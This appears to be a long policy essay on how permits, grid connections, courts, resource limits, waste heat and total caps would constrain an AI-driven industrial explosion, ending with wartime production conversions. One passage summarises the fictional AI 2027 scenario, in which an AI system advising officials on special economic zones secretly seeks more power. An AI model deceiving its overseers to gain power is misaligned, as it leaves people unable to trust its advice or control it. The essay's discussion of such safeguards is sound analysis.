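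Binder's fastest estimates, a doubling every four to eight months, assume that AGI eliminates regulatory delays entirely. According to the summary of his interview with Moorhouse, yearly doubling would hold even under "heavy regulation", but his calculations support this only for rules that cause short delays. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, raising the lag for buildings from zero to two years, with equipment taking about five weeks, cuts the growth rate from 0.75 to 0.48 and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 17. The drop is smaller than in the one-sector model because only buildings are delayed, and they make up about half of the capital that matters for growth. The calculation does not include annual caps or refused permits.

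*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes regulation among nine arguments against explosive growth, but leaves open how strong the regulatory response would be. Current law gives some idea of where that response would start.

### Environmental review in the United States

American environmental review is the best-documented permit system. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major actions before committing to them. It covers private plants that need federal land, money or certain federal permits. A privately funded factory on private land may avoid it, as most solar farms do, but would usually still need state pollution permits and local planning permission.

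Small federal actions usually qualify for a categorical exclusion, which takes days or weeks. An environmental assessment, the middle level of review, has a legal limit of one year. Projects likely to have significant effects need an environmental impact statement, which has a limit of two years, or three if the project is extraordinarily complex. Zapatka and Landau (2026) found in *NEPA by the Numbers* that 91 percent of about 32,000 energy-related reviews were categorical exclusions. That figure is a poor guide to reviews in an industrial explosion, however, because agencies tend to reserve the longer reviews for large projects.

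Agencies now complete environmental impact statements faster. The median time fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), and agencies finished 41 percent of the 2024 statements within two years. But 15 of the 1,903 statements since 2010 took between 13 and 14 years. These figures leave out any preparation before an agency announces the review. After finishing a statement, agencies typically take almost three more months to make a decision.

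In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court made approvals easier to defend. Opponents of an 88-mile crude oil railway in Utah argued that its environmental review should have covered the extra drilling and refining it would encourage. The court ruled that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should defer to agencies on how detailed a review should be. The ruling matters more for factories that build factories than for a railway, because their largest effect may be the mines, power plants and further factories that follow. An agency could lawfully approve each of these without studying the growth as a whole.

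The executive branch has tried to review projects much faster than the law requires. In April 2025 the Department of the Interior introduced emergency procedures for energy and mining projects, which allow about 28 days for an environmental impact statement and 14 for an environmental assessment. It approved the reopening of a Utah uranium mine after an 11-day review. The mine was an easy case because it disturbed little new land, but it shows that officials can drastically shorten some reviews without help from AGI.

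Congress also sent President Trump the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 1 December 2026, according to the White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026). Geman's *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (2026) reports that the bill would limit lawsuits, narrow and shorten reviews, and make issued permits harder to revoke. Energy companies, manufacturers and many unions supported it. Many environmental advocates opposed it, as did several tribal groups, which worried about consultation over historic sites.

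### Building times in China and the West

Denain and Rivière estimate that building a factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or 6 to 9 if money is no object. In most Western countries, it takes two years or more. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months.

If spending is spread evenly over construction, the average lag between spending and completion is four months for an eight-month build and one year for a two-year build. With *k* = 0.8, a rough calculation shows the economy doubling in about 13 months with the shorter build and 17 months with the longer one. Starting from the same size, the faster builder would have more than twice as much industry after five years, which could affect whether one country outgrows the rest.

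Permits explain only part of this gap. China also has more experienced builders, nearby suppliers and crews that work around the clock. Denain and Rivière report that American companies can completely refit an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months, as Ford did at a huge plant in Louisville. Because a refit avoids most of the construction and most of the permits, its speed doesn't show which of the two delays Western projects more, but it does show that installing production lines isn't the main delay.

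Chinese law gives officials 60 days to decide on a full environmental impact report and 30 days for a simpler form, not counting the time a company spends preparing the document. In 2019 the national government told local authorities to cut total approval time for construction projects to 120 working days. Many development zones also assess a whole site in advance, so that each new factory needs only a lighter review. Such a system would let companies join the queue for approval early, which slows exponential growth less than other arrangements.

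The European Union has also limited permitting times for industries it considers strategic. Under its Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024, authorities have 9 to 12 months to decide on strategic factories for equipment such as solar panels and batteries, and 12 to 18 months on other factories for such equipment. The Critical Raw Materials Act allows 27 months for strategic mines and 15 for processing plants. These limits exclude the time developers need to write their environmental reports. Even if every authority met its deadline, a chain of new mines, processing plants and factories could not double every year unless companies applied well in advance.

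A company can shorten the wait by building before it has final approval, as Tesla did with its plant near Berlin. Tesla began clearing the forest in February 2020 and built the plant under provisional permits, knowing that it might have to tear everything down. Without those permits, construction would have started two years later. Tesla had hoped to start production in July 2021 but received final approval only in March 2022, by which time the plant was ready. The remaining delay left billions of euros of equipment idle, which is the situation the lag formula describes.

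### Waiting for electricity

A finished factory still needs power, and in the United States new power plants wait in a queue while grid operators study whether the network can handle them. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited in *Industrial Mobilization Capacity*, a power project in 2008 took less than two years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating, but by 2022 it took more than five.

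Because developers can join the queues early, many request connections for projects they may never build. At the end of 2023, the queues held nearly 2,600 gigawatts of proposed plants and storage, over twice the capacity of all existing American power plants. Only about a fifth of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2018 had started operating by then. Speculative requests delay other projects because each request needs a study, and withdrawing it can change the results for neighbouring projects.

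Large users of electricity face a similar problem. Engel (2026), who runs the energy business of the risk-management company DNV, writes that grids cannot keep up with the growth of investment in AI data centres. Delays are costly because the buildings and chips may already be in place. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* cites an estimate that a 60-megawatt AI data centre would return 17.1 percent a year if it opened on time, 12.6 percent if three months late and 8.8 percent if six months late.

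To address the connection queue, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in June 2026 ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to examine their rules for connecting large users, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The permitting bill would require data centres to pay for the grid upgrades they need and would give the federal government more power to approve transmission lines between states.

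An automated factory could avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating its own electricity, but it would then have to wait for turbines or solar panels and any permits they need. Since electricity is already the slowest of the key industries to expand in Binder's model, the grid queue would probably matter most during the first doubling, while new factories still relied on the existing grid.

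### Whether AI could speed up review

AI could do much of the paperwork. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's PermitAI project has collected more than 120,000 documents from 60,000 federal reviews in a form that software can read. A system trained on them could draft sections, find earlier studies of similar sites and check applications for gaps. But nobody knows how much time this would save. Zapatka and Landau note that researchers have lacked the usable data to work out which parts of a review cause delays.

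Some parts of the process would stay slow no matter how good the software became. A survey of nesting birds has to wait for the nesting season, and people who live near a site need time to learn about a project and respond. Agencies could do more of this work in advance by studying a standard factory design or a whole industrial district once, then checking each new plant only for what is different about it. Zapatka and Landau found that reviews that built on an earlier, broader study were faster than ordinary ones, though they did not count the time spent on the broader study. Only 12 percent of the longer reviews for low-carbon energy used either kind. A country that planned to build the same factory hundreds of times would have far more reason to use them.

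The same technology would also make it cheaper to apply, object and sue. If companies could produce a complete application in an afternoon, they might submit one for every plausible site and decide later which to use, as developers already do in the queue for grid connections. Opponents could respond with thousands of detailed objections. Automated comments were a problem for agencies long before today's AI. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 federal internet rule were fake. Application fees and refundable deposits would discourage speculative applications, but a fee high enough to deter a robot manufacturer would shut out most local residents if objectors had to pay it too.

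If both applicants and permitting offices use AI, the number of permits decided will depend on how much authority officials give it. If AI drafts everything but a person still reads and signs each approval, an office might work several times faster than today, but its capacity would still be fixed. If AI systems also made the decisions, capacity could grow along with industry. That would remove almost all of the delay, but also most of the independent human judgment that permits are supposed to provide.

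Quick reviews can also create legal problems. The R Street Institute (2021) reported that agencies with short reviews, such as the US Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face lawsuits. The Forest Service also makes many contested decisions about logging, so this doesn't prove that quick reviews cause lawsuits. But if a hurried review leaves out something important, a court case could take up more time than the agency saved.

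### Courts and consultation when plants take months

Opponents could run out of time to sue over a plant before it was finished. Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026) reports that the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries warned the permitting bill would cut the period for suing from five years to 150 days. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. At that pace, a group that sued on the last permitted day would be challenging a plant that was almost complete, and the judge would still need months to decide.

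Courts can act faster in an emergency. In February 2020, within days of a complaint, a German court ordered Tesla to stop felling trees near Berlin, then let it continue a few days later. Temporary orders like this would become the most important remedy if construction took only months. Judges would have to rule on them after a few days' argument, probably before anyone had tested the technical evidence, and every month of delay could cost the owner a large share of the plant's value.

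Once a project is running, judges are reluctant to stop it. The Dakota Access oil pipeline opened in 2017. In 2020 a federal judge found that its environmental review was inadequate, cancelled its permission to cross under a reservoir and ordered the company to empty the pipeline. An appeals court upheld the cancellation but overturned the shutdown order, so oil kept flowing while the government prepared a new review. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court held that even a flawed review does not necessarily invalidate an approval, which makes a shutdown even less likely.

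Public consultation would have to come earlier to have any effect. A government could ask residents how much industry they would accept in a district, then approve plants quickly, without separate hearings, until the district reached that level. It could also require a new hearing each time the district's industry doubled. Conditions on how plants operate would also matter more. Inspectors can order a finished plant to reduce its noise or emissions, and owners would find those orders harder to ignore if they had deposited money in advance. Such conditions would work better for pollution than for the choice of site, because they can't restore a wetland that builders have filled in.

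### States and zones with looser rules

Exponential growth strengthens Binder's argument that a state that banned automated factories would lose them to its neighbours. Suppose a country has two states that start with equal amounts of industry, one with no delay and the other with a two-year wait that ties up all the capital. With *k* = 0.8, the permissive state has eight times as much industry as the strict one after five years, and the country has more than half as much as it would have had without delays. Strict rules in half the country would therefore delay national growth by only about nine months, even if no company moved.

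Factories can't move to a permissive state as easily as the argument assumes, because they need power lines, water and suppliers, and the state's residents might change their minds. In a poll described by Heatmap, 75 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, a shift of more than 40 points in a year. Districts full of noisy factories that employ almost nobody could provoke even stronger opposition. A national government could override local refusals, but only if it wanted the factories enough to risk angering voters.

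Governments have suspended environmental rules before when they considered a project urgent. A 2005 American law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any law that would delay border barriers, and limits court challenges to constitutional claims. In 2024 Congress exempted many subsidised chip factories from NEPA. Both exemptions apply to particular kinds of project, while a zone would exempt everything inside its borders.

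AI 2027, a fictional scenario by a group of AI forecasters, describes how such zones might spread. In 2028 the United States and China each create networks of special economic zones to speed up their military build-ups. AI systems plan the economy inside them, and "red tape is waived". Most of the new factories build more factories, and the zones produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. On their own the zones would double in about a year, but trade with the rest of the economy makes them grow faster. By late 2029 the zones are so crowded that governments open more around the world.

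The scenario is fictional and is not evidence that zones would grow at this rate, but it raises a problem that the growth models omit. The officials who waive the rules rely on advice from the AI system that runs the factories, and that system is secretly seeking more power. Even an honest system would have a conflict of interest if its supplier also profited from the zone. A government could reduce the danger by using a different developer's AI to advise its regulators and by keeping human inspectors who could enter a zone and stop work there.

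Davidson and colleagues suggest that China and the Gulf states could play a large part in an industrial explosion that includes chip production, partly because their rules are more permissive. National permit systems would then compete with each other as those of neighbouring states do, and limiting that competition would require mutual restraint between countries.

### Faster permits or a deliberate brake

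One argument for faster permits is the cost of delay. JPMorganChase cites a McKinsey estimate that major American projects take four to five years to get their permits, which holds up at least $1.1 trillion of investment. That wait is about twice the median time for an environmental impact statement because it includes other permits. The bank also cites a National Association of Manufacturers estimate that permit problems cost manufacturers $7.9 billion a year. This looks modest for today's factories, at about 0.3 percent of what American manufacturers add to the economy. The same delays would cost far more if industry could double every year, and the lost output would include housing and medicine as well as machines.

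Delay can also harm the environment. Lavelle and Gearino (2026), in *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles*, report that clean energy advocates considered permit reform crucial to replacing fossil fuels, though some environmentalists were sceptical. If an automated economy could install solar panels quickly but had to wait years for permission, it might burn more gas in the meantime. Pollution may also get worse if strict rules lead a company to build its factory somewhere with weak ones.

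Defenders of review, such as the Center for Progressive Reform, reply that it is rarely the main cause of delay. Zapatka and Landau point to financing, staff shortages and supply chains. Even if this is true today, automation would make permits a much more important limit by removing the other causes of delay. A 2.2-year review takes up about half the total time if construction takes another two years, but about four-fifths if robots finish the job in six months.

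Some people might want to keep the delay for that reason. A review can catch a mistake before construction starts, and a slower start would give governments time to settle taxes and public stakes while there were still few factories. Permits also already exist, whereas a new law to slow industry would have to pass despite lobbying from people who stood to profit from growth.

Ordinary permit delays, though, would be an unreliable way to slow an industrial explosion. Their length depends on staff numbers and lawsuits, they hold up hospitals along with robot factories, and companies that apply early can avoid much of the delay. A government that wanted slower growth could openly set a rate instead. If it approved new plants equal to a quarter of existing capacity each year, industry would double about every three years, and lawmakers could change the figure as they learned more. Officials would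 need an accurate count of capacity to enforce the limit, which would have to cover the special zones too.

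## Environmental limits on the size of industry

An annual cap slows growth but does not limit how large industry becomes. Limiting its size would require a total cap on how much industry may exist. Whether governments need one depends on how many times industry could double before it overheated the planet or ran short of fuel, minerals or land.

The table gives rough estimates, which assume that energy use grows in proportion to industry from today's 18 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) and that companies keep using each fuel or material until it runs short.

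| Limit | Doublings before it binds | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Warming of 1.5°C | Less than 1 | Probably none in time |
| Oil | 1 to 2 | Electricity, or liquid fuel from coal and gas |
| Iodine and caesium for thin solar panels | 2 to 3 | Seawater, other panel designs |
| Warming of 2°C | About 3 | Carbon-free energy |
| Natural gas | About 3 | Electricity |
| Copper | About 3 | Aluminium |
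| Tin for solar power systems | 5 to 6 | Other materials, poorer ores |
| New heat equal to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight | 6 | Solar power |
| Land for solar panels | 8 | Panels at sea |

### Oil and carbon

The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and can probably recover another 1,500 billion. Binder estimates that roughly 500 billion barrels went into building today's capital stock, as energy for making its steel, cement and machinery. Quadrupling that stock would take another 1,500 billion barrels, which is all the remaining recoverable oil. Ships, trucks and chemical plants would keep using oil in the meantime, so oil would probably run short before the second doubling was complete.

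Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times today's size, and coal a far larger one. Companies already make liquid fuel from both, so a country determined to burn fossil fuels could keep doing so after oil ran out. The climate is the tighter limit. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, cites an estimate that burning all fossil fuels could warm the world by 4 to 10°C.

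Warming had reached 1.37°C in 2025 and should pass 1.5°C in about four years, according to Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026). At that pace it would reach 2°C in about 19 years. Suppose instead that emissions grow in step with industry, and that industry's first two doublings take 4.3 and 2.3 years, as in one of Binder's cases, while later ones take a year each. Warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so it would pass 1.5°C in about three years, during the first doubling, and 2°C in less than eight years, soon after the third.

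With today's technology, giving up fossil fuels would slow growth a lot. Binder repeated his input-output calculation for an economy that runs on electricity from ordinary solar farms. The self-reproduction rate fell from 1.15 a year to 0.48, lengthening the doubling time from 7 months to 17. Power generation became the slowest part of the economy, because solar farms would take 1.6 years to generate the electricity needed to build them and everything they depend on.

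If one country obeyed a carbon cap and another of equal size ignored it, at these rates the second would have almost four times as much industry as the first after two years. Governments would therefore be under heavy pressure to break a cap, at least until solar power became quicker to build.

### How fast solar power could copy itself

The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce the energy needed to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. A power supply that puts all its output into building more of itself has a maximum growth rate of one divided by the payback time. With a ten-day payback time, it would take at least about a week to double.

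Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mainly because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. Most of a panel's mass protects it from decades of weather. As with other machines, such durability would be worth little in a fast-growing economy, where a panel that lasted one year would be enough.

Binder's design for such a panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. The film has two very thin layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. Robots would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. A square metre takes about 4 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts on average over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in about 28 hours. Including cables, converters, batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line raises this to about ten days.

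Factories also take energy and time to build. When Binder includes them, the fastest possible doubling takes about 16 days. If the factories need as much equipment as today's, it takes 32 days, not counting any construction delays.

The rest of the economy might not keep up with solar power. If energy were free but nothing else changed, Binder's maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would become the bottleneck. His panel also relies on unproven parts. The best laboratory cells of this type turn 28 percent of sunlight into electricity, but nobody makes them at the necessary scale, and the batteries need a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Binder used an AI model to help design the system and estimate how long its factories would take to build. Even if the true doubling time were ten times his estimate of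 16 days, solar power could still double about every five months.

Short-lived panels would create a large amount of waste. By Binder's figures, 100 TW would require at least 2.5 million square kilometres of film, containing about 170 million tonnes of plastic and 6 million tonnes of lead. Robots would have to replace nearly all of it every year. A company racing to expand would have little reason to collect the old film unless it could recover a deposit by doing so.

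### Minerals

At 100 TW, Binder's solar power system would need 9.1 million tonnes of iodine, but known reserves are 6.3 million. It would also need more caesium than known reserves contain. At 1,000 TW, or one petawatt (PW), it would need twice the known reserves of tin. Binder names tin as the limit at that scale, but his table shows that the system would also need 259 million tonnes of nickel, compared with reserves of 140 million. It would use 90 percent of copper reserves.

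Reserves are only what miners can profitably extract now, so they tend to grow when prices rise. Seawater contains iodine, and panels without caesium should be possible. The deep seabed holds more nickel than all reserves on land, but as of 2025 no company had mined it commercially, partly because the international authority in charge had not finished the rules.

Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would mean mining about as much again. In an economy ten times today's size, miners would be digging ore with about 0.15 percent copper, compared with 0.5 percent now. Below roughly 0.1 percent, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could avoid this by switching to aluminium, which is far more abundant, but motors would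 be about 1.3 times as large and heavy.

Poorer ores would barely slow growth. Binder finds that if mines needed two to three times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall by only about 0.02 a year. But poorer ores would greatly increase the damage around the mines. If copper output rose to five times today's level, the ore would contain about 0.25 percent metal, and miners would have to dig up ten times as much rock as they do now, about 46 billion tonnes a year.

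### Land

If the film delivered 40 watts per square metre on all the Earth's land, it would produce about 6 PW. This is 330 times today's energy use, or just over eight doublings. The true figure is lower, because 40 watts assumes a sunny site and the total includes Antarctica, though some panels could float on the sea. Naudé cites a calculation that the land would fill up in 250 to 300 years at a growth rate of about 1.8 percent a year, whereas it would take a little over eight years if energy use doubled annually.

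Solar panels on 1% of Earth's land could supply about 60 TW, over three times the power people use now. Panels on 10% could supply 600 TW, and panels on half could supply 3,000 TW. Protecting half of all land from solar panels would therefore prevent only the last doubling of the economy.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. According to NOAA's *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)* (2026), the Earth absorbs an average of 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, or about 122,000 TW in total. One percent of that is roughly 1,200 TW, or 2.4 watts per square metre. This is 67 times today's energy use, or about six doublings. The carbon dioxide people have added to the air now has about the same warming influence, at 2.37 watts per square metre. Six doublings of energy use could therefore heat the planet about as much as two and a half centuries of carbon dioxide emissions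 have, even if the energy came from nuclear power and emitted no carbon dioxide.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a formula for the warming. If new heat equals a fraction *f* of absorbed sunlight, and the surface starts at an absolute temperature *T*, about 288 kelvin, the surface warms by

*T* × ((1 + *f*)^(1/4) − 1).

The exponent is one quarter because the heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. With *f* = 0.01, the warming is 0.7°C.

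| Doublings from today | New heat | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 TW | 0.015 percent | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 1,200 TW | 1 percent | 0.7°C |
| 9 | 9,200 TW | 8 percent | 5°C |
| 12 | 74,000 TW | 60 percent | 36°C |

These figures are too low because they leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which could more than double the first few degrees of warming. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that about 6°C of rapid warming might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that at about 42°C the planet could start losing its oceans. Waste heat would go from being a minor problem to possibly causing a mass extinction in just over three doublings. The oceans would take years to warm up, so anyone relying on temperature measurements would be warned late.

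Others have calculated when waste heat would boil the oceans. This takes about 14 doublings of energy use, or 14 years at one doubling a year. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, gets just over 400 years if energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, and calls it implausible that growth would continue until waste heat mattered. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, consider 15 percent growth, for which their formula gives a little over 60 years. They leave out climate change, and Smith works for the space company Blue Origin, which would benefit if industry had to leave Earth. Naudé assumes 35 percent economic growth and gets 26 years after the invention of superintelligence, but makes an arithmetic mistake. Energy use should grow by 31.5 percent a year under Naudé's assumptions, which gives 30 years.

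### Why the source of the energy matters

These calculations apply to heat that the surface would not otherwise have received. Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion all release such heat, and so would power beamed from space. Most of the sunlight that hits a solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway, so Balbi and Lingam count only the extra light that panels absorb because they are darker than what they cover. If perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels covered a surface that had reflected 30 percent of the light, the added heat would be 30 percent of the power produced.

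They call this a lower bound because real panels are much less efficient, and correcting for that makes a large difference. Pale desert that receives 200 watts per square metre and reflects 30 percent absorbs 140 watts. A panel that reflects 5 percent absorbs 190 watts, including the 40 it delivers as electricity, which turns to heat when people use it. The panel adds 50 watts of heat to supply 40 watts of power. For the same 40 watts, a nuclear plant would add about 120 watts of heat, because it loses roughly two-thirds of its heat while generating electricity. On dark ground that reflects 10 percent, the panel would add 10 watts.

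Solar power can postpone the heat limit but not remove it. Supplying 1,200 TW would take panels covering an area the size of Africa. In pale desert, they would add as much as 3 watts per square metre averaged over the Earth, more than carbon dioxide adds now. The real effect would be somewhat smaller, because clouds and air keep some of the light reflected by deserts from escaping.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) overlooks this when it describes solar power as thermodynamically safe. There is also no fixed physical maximum to the rate at which the Earth can shed heat, since a warmer planet gives off more. The paper assumes there is one, beyond which ecosystems collapse, but doesn't estimate it. Ecosystems can change abruptly, as the paper says, but that depends on temperature, and today's waste heat adds only about a hundredth of a degree. Zhu and Zhu hope that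 AI will save more heat than it produces by reducing bureaucracy and conflict, but their main evidence is an example about planning better routes for cargo ships.

In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), Zhu and Zhu warn that the world has 6.5 years before ecological collapse. They take the heat needed to warm the Earth by another 0.3°C and divide it by the heat the Earth now gains each year. But they treat this yearly gain as waste heat, although all human energy use equals less than 3 percent of it. The gain comes mostly from greenhouse gases, so it would continue even without new data centres.

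### Rules that miss the total

Most environmental rules apply to one project at a time, as American environmental reviews do, or limit pollution per unit of output. Neither kind controls the total. If a law cuts emissions per tonne of steel by 90 percent and the steel industry doubles every year, total emissions will return to their original level in 40 months.

A fixed tax on pollution has a similar weakness, because owners who earn 70 percent a year on new factories might pay it and keep building. A cap on total emissions would limit pollution however profitable the factories were, if governments enforced it.

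The best example of a successful total cap is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It limited each country's production and use of CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and later amendments cut the limits for CFCs to almost nothing. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. Eventually every country joined. NOAA attributes the large fall in emissions to these controls.

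Even this cap took a long time to work. The three main CFCs were all declining in the atmosphere by the mid-2000s, but in 2025 the warming influence of CFCs and related gases was still 84 percent of its 1990s peak. Emissions of CFC-11, one of the three, rose again from 2013 to 2018 despite the ban, then fell quickly after scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China.

CFCs were also easier to control than industry as a whole, because only a few companies made them and substitutes were available within years. But some of the substitutes, HFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases. Over the past decade, growth in HFCs has cancelled out the climate benefit of the decline in older chemicals. Countries agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs too. A cap on industrial carbon could shift the damage in the same way, for example from emissions to mining, so governments would probably need several caps at once.

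Carbon markets combine a total cap with tradable quotas. The European Union has capped emissions from its power plants and heavy industry since 2005, and companies buy and sell permits to emit. By 2024 those emissions had fallen by about half, though other policies and cheaper renewable energy also helped. Governments issued too many permits at first, and in 2007 the price dropped almost to zero. A regional cap can reduce emissions within its borders but doesn't limit them elsewhere, and worldwide emissions reached a record in 2024, according to Earth System Science Data.

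### What a total cap could look like

Trading pollution permits lets the companies that can cut pollution most cheaply do so first. Tradable permits would also become extremely valuable in an industrial explosion, since their number would stay fixed while demand doubled. If governments gave them away permanently, as the EU gave away most of its permits in the early years, the first factory owners would capture that value. Auctioning one-year permits would bring the money to the public instead. But automated factories could outbid farms and hospitals, so governments might have to reserve some permits for essential services.

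Land reservations would be easier to enforce because solar farms are visible to satellites. The best precedent is Antarctica, where a 1991 agreement banned mining across about a tenth of the world's land. No country was mining there, so none had to close a mine. Other reservations would also be easier to agree on before companies had built on the land. But a reservation doesn't limit industry outside it, so a country could leave half its land untouched and still warm the planet with industry on the other half.

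A heat budget would limit the total new heat that people release. No government has adopted one, but Zhu and Zhu in effect propose one by arguing that total heat output should never exceed today's level. That limit is far stricter than the physics requires, because today's waste heat has about one-sixtieth the warming influence of carbon dioxide. A budget of 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, shared equally, would give each person about 150 kilowatts, compared with a little over 2 kilowatts now. That budget would be too generous unless the world had first dealt with greenhouse gases.

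Temperatures would lag behind the heat industry releases, so officials should base a heat budget on fuel burned, reactors running and land darkened, which they can count immediately. They would also need to count power beamed from space, which would otherwise be a loophole.

Zhu and Zhu's sequel would make AI's heat the tenth "planetary boundary", alongside the nine that scientists have proposed for the climate, fresh water and other natural systems. The Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *New White Paper Calls on AI Hyperscalers to Align with Planetary Limits* (2026) asks the companies that run the largest AI data centres to help society stay within the existing nine. Such voluntary commitments might be useful while a few companies do most of the building, but a company that ignored them could outgrow companies that honoured them.

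Stopping at a total cap would also be difficult. More than a third of a fast-growing economy's output would be machinery and construction. If growth stopped suddenly, those industries would have little to do except replace worn-out equipment, and their owners would lobby for a higher cap. Governments could slow growth gradually by lowering the annual cap as industry approached the total cap. For example, they could set each year's maximum growth rate at 70 percent multiplied by the unused share of the total cap. Industry could then grow by 35 percent a year when it was halfway to the total cap and by 7 percent when it was nine-tenths of the way there.

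### Whether growth could pay for the clean-up

Optimists reply that an economy with abundant labour and energy could afford to repair the damage. Robots could restore old mines, sort waste and replant forests, work that people often neglect because it is expensive. Manufacturers could find substitutes for scarce materials, as they did for CFCs. Machines could also remove carbon dioxide from the air on a scale that would be unaffordable today.

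The energy needed for carbon removal is large but attainable. Carbon dioxide has risen from about 278 parts per million before industrialisation to 426 in 2025, an increase of about 1,150 billion tonnes. The oceans and land have absorbed about as much again and would release some of it as the concentration fell, so returning to the old level could mean removing up to 2,300 billion tonnes. At roughly 8 gigajoules per tonne, about what some of today's machines use, that would take 100 TW for nearly six years. 100 TW is over five times the rate at which people use energy now, but only a tenth of the rate in a 1,000 TW economy.

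Setting aside a tenth of output for clean-up would lengthen a one-year doubling time by only about six weeks, so the optimists are probably right that a rich automated economy could afford it. But someone would have to make owners pay, and much of the damage would happen before the clean-up. Warming could pass 1.5°C during the first doubling, when the economy would still be too small to remove much carbon. Removing carbon later would not bring back extinct species. Waste heat cannot be cleaned up, because any machine built to do so would release more heat. People could offset it by reflecting sunlight back into space, but that would carry its own risks.

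Some economists hope the economy could keep growing under a cap by producing more value from the same energy and materials. Murphy thinks this could continue only for a while, partly because electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient. If the economy kept growing tenfold each century while its resource use stayed constant, food, energy and materials would eventually cost almost nothing relative to incomes. Murphy considers that absurd, because one person could then buy them all and raise prices. The argument is less convincing where laws can prevent monopolies, but it shows that growth under a cap would depend heavily on who controlled the scarce resources.

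Binder estimates that a cap on total output at 16 times today's level, or four doublings, would still let everyone live like a wealthy American. If energy use rose as much, solar panels could supply it from about 5 percent of the world's land. Nuclear power could supply it with about a quarter of carbon dioxide's current warming influence. Growth beyond that point would mostly help rivals compete with each other, so a cap would work only if it bound all the main rivals at once.

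## Turning civilian factories and robots to military use

Rivals would be slow to accept a cap on industry, because a country that gives up factories also gives up the weapons they could make. Military convertibility is how quickly and fully a country can switch civilian factories and robots to making weapons or fighting. Converting a factory takes new tools, new suppliers and usually months of work, while a general-purpose robot might need only new instructions. For example, a robot that loads trucks for a supermarket could start loading them for an army the same day.

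The closest familiar idea is nuclear latency, the position of a state that could build a nuclear weapon within months but has not done so. Japan, for example, has separated plutonium and skilled engineers but no nuclear weapons. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium so that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Negotiators could set such limits because every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few plants can make. Drones and robots have no equivalent ingredient. They also matter only in large numbers, so the relevant measure is how fast a country could build a whole arsenal.

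According to Binder, war planners funded Leontief's input-output tables to learn how fast industry could switch to making arms, and planners worried about a war with the Soviet Union later used the method to study remobilisation. Input-output analysis, the main tool for estimating how fast automated factories could multiply, was therefore developed partly to answer military questions.

### Past conversions

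Denain and Rivière collected cases in which demand for a product suddenly jumped. They give a yearly multiplier for output in each case, and the doubling times below follow from these multipliers.

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
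| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| American and EU artillery shells, since 2022 | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, since 2022 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

Output can rise suddenly and then level off, which is not visible in these averages. Wanek (2026), in *Arsenal in Transition*, reports that the United States made 331 tanks in 1940, 4,052 in 1941, 24,997 in 1942 and 29,497 in 1943. Output grew twelvefold, then sixfold, then by less than a fifth. It levelled off mainly because the army wanted fewer tanks. By 1943 the country's 16 tank plants could have made 7,705 tanks a month, but output peaked at about 4,000 a month and four of the plants closed.

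Other weapons followed a similar path. The United States made 296,429 aircraft between July 1940 and July 1945. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) values American munitions output at $8.5 billion in 1941 and $61.3 billion in 1944, at constant prices. The country devoted 11 percent of its output to war in 1941 and 43 percent in 1944. Synthetic rubber production rose from about 8,400 tons in 1941 to 753,000 tons in 1944, after Japan had captured the source of nine-tenths of the natural rubber.

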